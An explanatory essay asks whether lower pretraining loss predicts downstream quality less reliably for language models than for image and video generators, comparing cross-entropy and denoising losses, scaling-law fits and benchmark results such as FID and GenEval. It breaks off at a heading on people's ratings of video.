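# Does lower training loss predict quality less reliably for text models than for image and video models?

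## What loss and quality mean for text, image and video models

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, video or sound after training on a large collection of examples. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts those examples. The *pretraining loss* is the average loss in the first and longest phase of training. Researchers normally measure it on held-out data, examples that the network did not train on, and "loss" alone means this held-out figure.

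Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, predicts loss well. Researchers have fitted *scaling laws* for text, images, video and mathematics. These are formulas that predict loss or quality from model size, data or compute. But people care about *downstream quality*, which is how well a model does what its users want, such as writing code that runs or making a picture that matches the request. The question is whether loss predicts that quality less reliably for language models than for image and video models.

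Forecasters care about this question because several of their methods rely on loss. The essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fits benchmark accuracy to the loss of the GPT-3 language models and extends the loss with a published scaling law. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a paper from the research group Epoch, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used loss to estimate how much output an expert judge would need to tell a model's text from a human's. They turned this into a rough upper bound on the compute needed for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's interactive version of the model, with its default inputs, gave a median arrival year of 2036. It adds that those inputs extend historical trends and do not represent the staff's overall view.

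Developers rely on the same link in daily work. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes a rule of thumb that lower pretraining loss means better downstream results, which they use to choose models, decide when to stop training and allocate resources. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), however, argues that clear scaling laws cover only validation loss on one fixed body of data, and that the step from there to downstream evaluations is "much more contested".

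A limited search found no study or essay claiming outright that scaling is messier for text than for images. The nearest published comparison suggests almost the opposite. *Fluid* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-to-image models, starts from the observation that scaling up has helped autoregressive models (which generate output piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones) less in vision than in language. But this observation is about how much scaling helps, and loss could perfectly predict a model type's gains from scale even if those gains were small.

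### Cross-entropy, the loss of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model $q$ gave to the token that actually occurred:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss in nats per token. A loss of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4, equivalent to choosing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens.

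Write $p$ for the true distribution of the data. Over enough held-out text, the average approaches $-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$, and adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ inside the sum splits it in two:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the data is, and it is the loss that would remain even for a predictor that knew every true probability. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using $q$ in place of $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose the next word is "yes" three times in four and "no" otherwise. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 nats. The entropy is 0.562 nats, so a better model could lower the loss by at most 0.131 nats.

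In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) use this identity to interpret fitted scaling curves. The constant that a curve levels off towards is the *irreducible loss*, their estimate of the entropy. The rest of the loss is the *reducible loss*, their estimate of the KL divergence. This interpretation depends on their stated assumption that a large enough model with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

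A falling cross-entropy on a given dataset means the model fits that dataset more closely. The value per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may cut a sentence into ten tokens and another into fifteen, so their losses in nats per token are not directly comparable. Researchers who compare models across tokenizers often use bits per byte instead.

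### The denoising loss of image and video models

Most image and video generators work by diffusion. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them in proportions that depend on a noise level $t$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The network receives $x_t$ and must predict the noise. To generate a picture, the finished system starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The *denoising loss* is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over noise levels with chosen weights $w_t$:

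$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models, and their loss has the same form. They commonly move along a straight line between image and noise and predict the velocity, $\epsilon - x_0$.

The weights matter because a model's error differs from one noise level to another, and the loss combines these errors into one number. In an invented example with two noise levels, model A has an error of 0.80 under light noise and 0.10 under heavy noise, while model B has 0.70 and 0.15. With equal weights B has the lower loss, 0.425 against 0.45. If heavy noise counts three times as much as light noise, A has the lower loss, 0.275 against about 0.288, though neither network has changed. Switching the prediction target from the noise to the clean image has a similar effect, since it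 multiplies the error at each level by $(\sigma_t/\alpha_t)^2$. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) point out that changing the weights doesn't change the ideal solution. But real networks fall short of the ideal, and they call the losses of different formulations "incomparable". The choice of weights alone can therefore make loss and sample quality disagree. Cross-entropy doesn't require this choice, because the rules of probability give the log probability of each token the same weight in the total.

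The denoising loss has an irreducible part too. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so even the best possible prediction, an average over them, has some error. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, derived this minimum loss. For clean-image prediction, it is close to zero under light noise and rises to the full variance of the data under heavy noise. Developers usually do not know its value, so they cannot tell whether a denoising loss of 0.2 is nearly perfect or poor. Xu and colleagues conclude that the raw loss can be used to rank models only under the same setting.

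Some image generators also use cross-entropy, because they turn images into tokens and predict those. Comparing a language model with a diffusion model changes both the medium and the loss.

### How researchers measure quality

The usual measure of quality for language models is *benchmark accuracy*, the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. Small models often score near chance on hard tests, and accuracy then can't be used to distinguish a slightly better model from a slightly worse one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) instead measures the bits per byte that a model assigns to the correct answer on tests of school mathematics, trivia and programming. This measure changes smoothly as models improve, but it is itself a kind of loss, so its agreement with pretraining loss is weaker evidence that loss predicts quality than accuracy's agreement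 would be.

Researchers measure *human preference* by showing people two models' outputs for the same request and recording which they choose. This method works for any medium and comes closest to measuring what users want, but each comparison costs more.

For images the standard automatic measure is *FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A researcher passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and records the internal features it computes. Each set yields a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the distance between real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images is

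$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower FID is better, though zero is unattainable in practice. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) computed FID between two separate sets of 8,192 real images and got 5.33 for ImageNet and 2.44 for a collection of faces. A model near those values has no room left to improve its FID at that sample size, whatever its loss. FID can also disagree with human judgments. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that it underrates diffusion models on faces, which ImageNet's categories represent badly. When loss and FID disagree, FID may therefore be the one that is wrong. FID is also a poor measure of whether an image fits its prompt, so researchers add tests such as GenEval, which checks generated images against the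 objects and relations in the prompt.

### Three claims that often pass as one

The *loss-to-quality relationship* is the curve that gives downstream quality as a function of pretraining loss. A *model family* is a set of models that share objective, architecture, data and data encoding, and differ only in size or training length. "Scaling is predictable" can then mean any of these:

- (a) Loss is predictable from compute.
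- (b) Within one model family, quality is predictable from loss.
- (c) The same loss-to-quality curve holds across families.

Evidence for (a) is not evidence for (b). Fan and colleagues make this distinction for images, and suspect that validation loss follows regular power laws but that FID and GenEval may not. For text, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skip loss altogether. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they fit the logarithm of benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Their good fits are evidence that text benchmark results can be predicted, but they don't test whether loss predicts them.

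An experiment on images gives the plainest case in which only one of claims (b) and (c) holds. In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended Qwen3 language models to read and produce image tokens, and repeated the training with different image tokenizers. With one tokenizer fixed, lower loss on text-to-image prediction went with better pictures, but the relationship between loss and picture quality shifted from one tokenizer to another. Vocabulary size explains part of the shift, because a uniform guess among 1,024 image codes has a loss of 6.9 nats, and one among 16,384 codes has a loss of 9.7 nats. Correcting for vocabulary size removed some of the shift, and Li and colleagues link the remainder to how faithfully each tokenizer can reconstruct an image. The loss on captions, where every model shared one text vocabulary,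 gave a more consistent signal across tokenizers.

For language models, the evidence on (c) is mixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that training runs all fell on one curve across several model sizes and strategies for expanding the training data. Earlier, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had reported models with the same loss but different accuracy.

### Three kinds of mess

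"Messy" also needs splitting up, because each kind does different damage to a forecast.

*Scatter* is the spread of points around a curve. It widens the error bars, and averaging over many tests often reduces it. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that individual tasks scale very differently, though extrapolation still beats chance.

A *shift* is a movement of the whole curve when the setup changes, as with the image tokenizers. Each family may follow its own curve closely, but a curve fitted to one family will give wrong predictions for another, and adding more points from the first family will not correct them.

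*Jumps and reversals* are features of the curve's shape. Quality may stay at chance and then climb steeply, or it may fall while loss improves. Extrapolation fails in both cases even without noise, because the points before the bend contain little information about what follows it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sort text benchmarks more finely, into one orderly type and five irregular ones. Their "noisy" and "trendless" tasks mostly show scatter, while their "inverse", "nonmonotonic" and "breakthrough" tasks show reversals and jumps. They separately treat shifts, in which the trend changes with the experimental setting.

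### What an average can conceal: 1,000 tokens

A 1,000-token text might contain 10 tokens that carry the answers to arithmetic problems. If a new model lowers the loss on this text by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total loss falls by 10 nats.

The whole gain could fall on the 10 answers, 1 nat each. A gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by $e$, so each right answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. If each right answer had a probability of 0.20 before, it now has a probability of 0.54. A system that always outputs the most likely token would then get all 10 right, though it may have got none right before.

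The gain could also be spread entirely over the other 990 tokens, making each about 1% more probable and leaving the answers' probabilities unchanged. The model could even get worse at arithmetic. If loss rose by 1 nat on every answer and fell by a total of 20 nats on the other tokens, the average would still improve by 0.01 nats per token.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) notes that scaling laws average over mixed test data, so improvement may be uneven across its parts. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* stresses that small drops in loss could be disproportionately valuable, since the last few wrong tokens may matter most. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* worries that developers could run out of new scientific papers, add unrelated text, and see overall loss fall with no rise in scientific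 ability. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* leans towards the commenter's view for ordinary web text, suggesting that better prediction of forum posts and celebrity gossip should still help with hard mathematics, but by less and less.

Both outcomes are possible, and the average loss alone doesn't show which one occurred. Models within a family share the same data and architecture, so the gains may occur in much the same places at each level of loss, and a steady curve between loss and quality can then appear. Changing the data mixture may change where the gains occur, which is one way the curve can shift. The same arithmetic applies to image models, where a denoising loss averages over the whole image and over noise levels, so a deformed hand that fills 1% of the picture may have little effect on the loss.

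## One architecture trained on text, images, video and mathematics

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of media dates from 2020, when Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI trained one type of network on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, and compared the losses with OpenAI's existing figures for language. Every network was a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-3, which predicts each token from the ones before it. All of them were trained on cross-entropy, so the loss function was the same for every medium.

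The images came from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million web pictures, which the team shrank to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. The model received each picture as a sequence of colour values, three per pixel, so a 32×32 picture became 3,072 tokens. For other runs, a separate network compressed 64×64 pictures into 256 or 1,024 codes each. The video set held about 100 hours of short clips, which the model received as sequences of 16 frames, with 256 codes per frame. A program generated the mathematics problems, which covered algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other topics. The model received these as characters, and only those in the answer counted towards the loss.

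The comparison was only partly controlled. The language figures came from separate training runs, reported for GPT-3 and in an earlier OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues. Language models worked best with a width-to-depth ratio about ten times that of image and mathematics models. A token may be a colour value, a compressed patch, a character or a piece of a word, so a loss of 2 nats per token in one medium is not equivalent to the same loss in another.

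### The formula and its exponents

One formula fitted every medium:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is model size, compute or amount of data. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and the second term is the reducible loss. The constant $x_0$ sets the scale, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks. Multiplying compute by 100 multiplies the reducible loss by $100^{-\alpha}$, so an exponent of 0.10 leaves 63% of it.

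The table gives the compute fits, and its last two columns are calculated from them. A petaflop-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| Medium | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss with 100 times more compute | Whole loss at 1 and at 100 petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none fitted | 0.048 | unknown | 2.57 → 2.06 (−20%) |
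| Images, 8×8 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 58% | 3.16 → 3.14 (−0.6%) |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 52% | 2.70 → 2.67 (−1%) |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 37% | 2.35 → 2.30 (−2%) |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 48% | 1.17 → 1.07 (−9%) |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 54% | 0.29 → 0.21 (−28%) |

Language improves most slowly as measured by the exponents, but its whole loss improves far more than that of images. The two comparisons give different results because the language exponent describes the whole loss, while the others describe only the part above a fitted floor. A small exponent means slow improvement, which can still be predictable.

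Raising the resolution of the same pictures from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels lowered the image exponent from 0.19 to 0.10. By the fitted laws, a model would need about 1,900 petaflop-days to come within 1 nat per picture of a perfect model's loss at 8×8, and about $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ petaflop-days at 32×32. The first figure is less than a third of the compute used to train Gopher, a language model that DeepMind built in 2021, and the second is out of reach. So there is no single exponent for images to compare with one for text.

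The fits were good but had exceptions. Very small image and video models did worse than the formula predicts, perhaps because they had too few parameters to handle thousands of positions. For mathematics, training loss followed a power law less closely than test loss did. Henighan and colleagues suspect that the mix of problems is the cause, since the generator often repeats easy problems and may never produce some hard ones.

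They also tracked the loss on each of 1,000 test pictures, and nearly all followed the same kind of smooth curve as the average. A quick check of text passages showed the same pattern. This is some evidence that the average doesn't hide erratic behaviour in individual examples, though each picture's loss is itself an average over thousands of tokens.

### Why language has no floor in the table

The language curve showed no clear bend, so Henighan and colleagues couldn't tell where it would level off, even from the largest GPT-3 models. They therefore fitted language without an irreducible term, but did not claim that the entropy of language is zero.

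Leaving out the floor makes a curve look shallower. If the reducible loss $R$ falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, the whole loss $L$ falls at the rate

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} = \alpha\,\frac{R}{L}$$

If two fifths of the language loss were reducible, the measured slope of 0.048 would correspond to $\alpha = 0.12$, steeper than the 0.10 for 32×32 images. The 2020 data can't rule this out.

The contrast also appeared within single networks, which hints that it was more than an accident of separate experiments. The models that produced pictures from captions predicted both picture and caption tokens. As model size grew, the loss on picture tokens fell with an exponent of 0.16 towards a floor of 2.0, while the loss on caption tokens fell with an exponent of 0.037 and the team could not fit a floor. But the same objection applies, because the caption exponent again describes the whole loss.

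Later work put a floor under text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) fitted this formula to text, images, speech, code and molecules, and to images and speech paired with text. All the models shared one architecture, and those in the single-medium fits had from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The fitted values were $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.22$ for text, and $\alpha = \beta = 0.13$ for images.

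Dividing a compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens makes both terms shrink at the same rate. The reducible loss then falls as a power of compute, with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 0.10 for text and 0.065 for images. When both fits include an irreducible loss, the reducible loss falls faster for text, the reverse of the order in the 2020 table. The datasets and the image encoding had also changed, so neither order looks like a fixed property of the medium.

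Exponents from such fits are also quite uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and found that their published values fit the data poorly.

A small error in the estimated irreducible loss can be a large fraction of the reducible loss. Henighan and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss of a 16×16 picture at 2,013 nats from the trend in dataset size and 2,023 nats from the trend in compute. These estimates agree to within half a per cent, but the 10-nat gap is about half of the fitted reducible loss at 100 petaflop-days, which is only about 21 nats per picture. The gap barely affects forecasts of the total loss, but it matters for forecasts of the reducible loss, which is what distinguishes one model from another when their total loss is close to the irreducible loss.

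### Two tests of quality

Henighan and colleagues mostly measured loss, but two of their experiments bear on quality. In the first, they took models trained on 32×32 images, replaced the output layer with a classifier, and trained the whole network further to name the objects in ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. The error rate fell as a smooth power law in model size, and it kept falling above 10 million parameters, where the generative loss was already close to its minimum.

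Under the fitted law for model size, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the loss from about 2.41 to 2.36 nats per token, or 2%. Someone watching the raw loss would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, although the classifier was still improving at its old rate. The reducible loss, however, falls by 26% over the same range. Reducible loss and classification error both follow power laws in model size, so each is also a power law in the other, and error therefore changes smoothly with loss, but steeply near the loss floor.

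Henighan and colleagues infer that the "last few bits" of loss hold much of the information about what a picture shows. They also say that pretraining may instead have kept the classifier from overfitting (memorising its training photographs). Classification tests what a network has learned about pictures rather than how good its own pictures look. They give no score for the quality of generated images and only show examples of completed images, which become more photorealistic as the models grow.

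The mathematics experiment is a more direct test of whether loss determines quality. The team trained models on generated problems at difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels 1 to 19. Larger models did better on problems harder than any in training, but only because they had lower training loss. Models of different sizes with the same training loss performed almost identically at every difficulty, in accuracy as well as in loss.

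This supports claim (b), that quality is predictable from loss within one model family, for a medium that consists of characters. But it is a favourable case, because the loss covered only the answers, so unrelated tokens could not dilute it, and each answer was either right or wrong.

The result was similar for images, measured by loss instead of accuracy. Among models trained on YFCC100M, loss on ImageNet images depended on the YFCC100M loss, and model size mattered only through its effect on that loss.

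A footnote to the mathematics results gives contrary evidence. On two types of probability problem, larger models had a worse loss than some smaller ones but a higher accuracy. This can happen because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose that on every problem a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong answer 0.4. It gets nothing right, and its average loss is 1.2 nats. A larger model might give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on four problems in ten and 0.001 on the other six. It gets 40% right, but its average loss is about 4.2 nats. Henighan and colleagues left both problem types out of their main mathematics trends because the poor losses would have dominated them, so the published curve is tidier than one for the full test set would be.

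For language, the paper adds only a few examples from GPT-3. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models favoured small numbers like those in the question, mid-sized ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24. As the models grew, the probability of the right answer rose smoothly, while the kind of mistake changed in stages. These examples illustrate the pattern but are too few to test it.

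### A correction to the best model size

Henighan and colleagues were most surprised to find that, in every medium, the model size that gave the lowest loss for a given compute budget $C$ seemed to grow as about $C^{0.7}$. Ten times more compute would then call for a model five times larger but only twice as much data. This finding has held up less well than their others.

Hoffmann and colleagues revisited this for language with more than 400 models and found an exponent near 0.5, which means that parameters and data should each grow about 3.2-fold when compute grows tenfold. They traced much of the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and is usually lowered towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all models and measured the loss partway through long runs, before the learning rate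 had come down. These losses were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have given, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla later outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute and over four times as much data, which confirmed the correction.

The criticism was aimed at the language study, but Henighan and colleagues also read losses from the middle of training runs, so their figures for other media probably share the bias. Newer estimates no longer give one exponent for all media. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained one model on language and vision and found that the best model size for language grew with compute with an exponent of 0.47. The exponent for data was 0.10 higher for vision than for language, though an architecture that activates only part of the network for each token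 halved that gap.

The correction affected the loss laws less than it affected the advice on model size, because a curve can be smooth even when every point on it lies slightly too high. Extending the curve far is riskier. Henighan and colleagues noticed that their compute law, if extended, eventually predicts a lower loss than their law for dataset size allows, so at least one of the trends must break down before that point. Changing the model-size exponent by 5% moved the crossing point a long way.

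### Video models trained by diffusion

The 2020 study didn't cover models trained on a denoising loss. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fitted a law of the same general form to four models with 17 to 260 million parameters, then checked it by training two larger ones. The predicted losses were off by 0.03% for a model with 1.07 billion parameters and by 0.15% for one with 0.72 billion parameters trained on much more data. These are percentages of the whole loss, including a fitted floor of 0.486, so the percentage errors in the reducible part are larger.

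This precision required careful tuning. Yin and colleagues report that video diffusion models are more sensitive than language models to the learning rate and to the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. They estimated the exponent relating the best model size to compute both from the fitted formula and directly from the runs. The two estimates differed by under 4% with tuned settings, where the direct estimate was 0.41, and by 30% with fixed, poorly chosen settings. The researchers did not test quality, citing the lack of a standard measure for video.

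Tencent used scaling fits to help choose the size of its video model, *HunyuanVideo* (2024). The developers trained image models of seven sizes, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and found that the best size grew with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.56}$. The exponent for video was 0.36, but each video run started from an image model that already lay on the best image curve, so this exponent isn't comparable with one for training from scratch. The developers chose 13 billion parameters based on the fits and the costs of training and running the model. The fits cover only the first, low-resolution stage of training.

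The most thorough test of extrapolation is also the most recent. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained video diffusion models from scratch on footage from cars. To fit loss against size they trained 72 models in 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and gave each one 10 million clips. The fitted curve missed the best loss at each size by 0.56% on average. Across about 200 runs, the lowest loss for a given amount of compute followed

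$$L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955\,C^{-0.154}$$

with $C$ in units of $10^{12}$ operations. The exponent is close to the 0.14 that Henighan and colleagues found for video, despite the different loss, data and encoding.

Before training a model with 9 billion parameters, Besnier and colleagues predicted that it would reach a loss of 0.0753. It reached 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so even a forecast of no improvement would have been off by only 6%. The larger model achieved about three fifths of the predicted improvement. Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the learning rate, which they had to cut during training to keep the model stable. This fits the sensitivity that Yin and colleagues describe.

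Besnier and colleagues also scored the videos with FVD, the video counterpart of FID. FVD compares features from a network trained on video, and the table adds scores computed with two such networks, I3D and VideoMAE. Lower is better throughout the table.

| Parameters | Validation loss | FID | FVD (I3D) | FVD (VideoMAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.1153 | 26.9 | 176.0 | 198.4 |
| 135 million | 0.0967 | 10.7 | 68.4 | 116.9 |
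| 447 million | 0.0886 | 8.7 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.0828 | 5.6 | 33.9 | 89.5 |
| 9 billion | 0.0781 | 4.9 | 37.2 | 75.9 |

The losses were measured after 10 million clips, or 12 million for the largest model, so they only approximately match the quality scores. Quality improves as loss falls from each model to the next larger one, except that the 9-billion-parameter model scores worse on one version of FVD while improving on the other two measures. Five models from one family are enough to show a trend, but too few to determine whether that reversal is noise.

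### Is the loss of text models harder to predict?

Text loss has followed regular curves under both next-token and diffusion objectives, so nothing here suggests that it is less regular than image loss. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws for ordinary next-token models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to text diffusion models and found a higher irreducible loss but the same balanced growth of parameters and data. Image diffusion loss also follows a regular law once the formula includes the minimum loss that Xu and colleagues estimate.

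Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct comparison in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. In 268 runs, they trained single networks on varying proportions of text, image and audio tokens, and fitted one formula for the loss in each medium. They then predicted the loss in each medium for three further runs. Eight of the nine predictions came within 2.6% of the measured loss, and six within 1.1%.

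The clear miss was in predicting text loss, when Khandelwal and colleagues took a model trained only on text and continued its training on a mixture that was four fifths images and audio. The text loss jumped and didn't settle. The text prediction held in a similar run with a mixture that was mostly text, so the sudden change of data is a more likely cause than the medium. The comparison is also imperfect because the image and audio losses include the accompanying text.

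If anything, some practical difficulties are greater outside text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that image and audio data lose most of their value after about two passes, sooner than earlier work had found for text, so a forecast has to account for how much fresh data remains. This may depend on the training objective. When Besnier and colleagues cut their driving footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated it almost 200 times, the loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They suspect that drawing new noise on every pass makes old clips act like new ones.

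Text therefore has no visible disadvantage on claim (a). Its loss falls about as regularly as that of images, though it may fall faster or slower depending on the encoding and the estimate of irreducible loss. If scaling is less regular for text, the reason must be that loss predicts quality less reliably.

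## Stable Diffusion 3 and video models: lower loss, better-liked output

Stable Diffusion 3 provides the strongest evidence that loss predicts quality outside text. Esser and colleagues trained image models of increasing size, up to 8 billion parameters, and compared validation loss with benchmark scores and people's preferences. They found loss "highly correlated" with both, and regard it as a simple, general measure of model performance.

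These are flow models, which learn to predict velocity. An autoencoder, a separate network that stays fixed during this training, compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the flow model learns to generate these grids instead of pixels. The team trained each image model for 500,000 steps on 256×256-pixel pictures, 4,096 per step, and measured its loss every 50,000 steps on COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs.

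Esser and colleagues computed the validation loss at evenly spaced noise levels, leaving out pure noise, and averaged the results to get a steady reading. The training formula they chose draws the middle noise levels more often, so the validation loss they correlated with quality is not quite the quantity that training lowered.

In a smaller study of video, the team took trained image models and trained them further on 16-frame clips for 140,000 steps, with 512 clips per step. They measured the loss every 5,000 steps on Kinetics, a collection of short clips of human actions.

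The loss of both image and video models fell smoothly as model size and training time increased. Image models with lower loss tended to score better on GenEval and on T2I-CompBench, another test of whether images match their prompts, and people tended to prefer their images. For video, the team compared loss only with human preference and found a similar correlation. They describe the correlations as strong but give no coefficients.

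The image models shared one training formula, architecture, autoencoder, dataset and batch size. Only the largest model departed from the common settings, because its learning rate had to be changed after 300,000 steps to stop training from diverging. Since the models form a single family, the result supports claim (b), that quality is predictable from loss within a family, but doesn't test whether one curve fits several families.

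### One smooth average and six uneven skills

Esser and colleagues published GenEval scores for four model sizes, which allow a closer check. A model's depth is its number of transformer blocks. The depth-24 model has 2 billion parameters and the depth-38 model has 8 billion.

| Depth | Overall | Single object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
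| 18 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 38 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

These models generate 512×512-pixel images, while the losses in the scaling study come from training at 256×256, so the scores and losses don't correspond exactly. But larger models had lower losses, so reading down a column shows roughly how each skill changes as loss falls.

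The overall score rises from each model to the next. The colours score falls from 0.78 to 0.67 and never returns to 0.78. The position score more than doubles between the first two models, stalls, and then rises again. Most of the gain in the counting score comes between the first two models. Depth has a correlation of 0.99 with the overall score and −0.14 with the colours score.

The overall score is the plain average of the six skills. Between depths 18 and 24, gains of 0.18 in position and 0.11 in counting outweighed the drop of 0.11 in colours, and the average rose by 0.04.

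Some of the unevenness is chance. Fan and colleagues ran GenEval with its 553 official prompts and four pictures for each, or about 370 pictures per skill. If Esser and colleagues did the same and every picture were an independent trial, the drop between the first two colour scores would be more than three times its standard error of about 0.03. But pictures made from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, which could double the error, and a table with six skills and three steps gives 18 chances for a fluke. The drop in colours is probably real, while the dip in position from 0.34 to 0.33 is too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in the overall score from 0.62 to 0.64 is only about one and a half standard errors.

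A forecaster could therefore have extrapolated the average with some success, but a forecast for colours from the same models would have failed. This affects the comparison with text because an average over image skills will look more regular than a single text benchmark, even if image and text models behave identically.

### What a correlation of −0.98 is worth

*Infinity* (2024) reports correlation coefficients between loss and quality scores, which the Stable Diffusion 3 study does not. Infinity is a text-to-image model that predicts a picture as bits at each scale, from coarse to fine. Its developers trained five sizes, from 125 million to 4.7 billion parameters, with the same settings on 10 million examples at 256×256 pixels. Validation loss had a correlation of −0.983 with GenEval, −0.981 with ImageReward and −0.979 with HPSv2. The correlations are negative because a lower loss goes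 with a higher score. Infinity generates pictures autoregressively, so the strong correlation isn't limited to diffusion and flow models.

Coefficients this high are easier to get than they look, because any two measures that improve steadily with model size will correlate strongly. In the GenEval table, depth alone reaches a coefficient of 0.99. A harder test would compare a small model after long training with a large one after short training, at the same loss. If loss is what matters, the two should score alike, as models of different sizes did on Henighan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Neither the Stable Diffusion 3 team nor the Infinity team gives numbers for that comparison.

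ImageReward and HPSv2 also only estimate human judgement, using networks trained on human rankings to predict which pictures people will prefer. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of pictures made from prompts about colours, shapes, numbers and relations, and found no score that agreed strongly with people in every category. ImageReward's rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Averaging over many pictures cancels much of this disagreement, so ImageReward may still rank whole models well, but averaging won't cancel a consistent bias towards a certain look. Infinity's developers ran a study with human judges, but it compared their 2-billion-parameter model with rival systems rather than with smaller and larger versions of Infinity.

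### People's ratings of video

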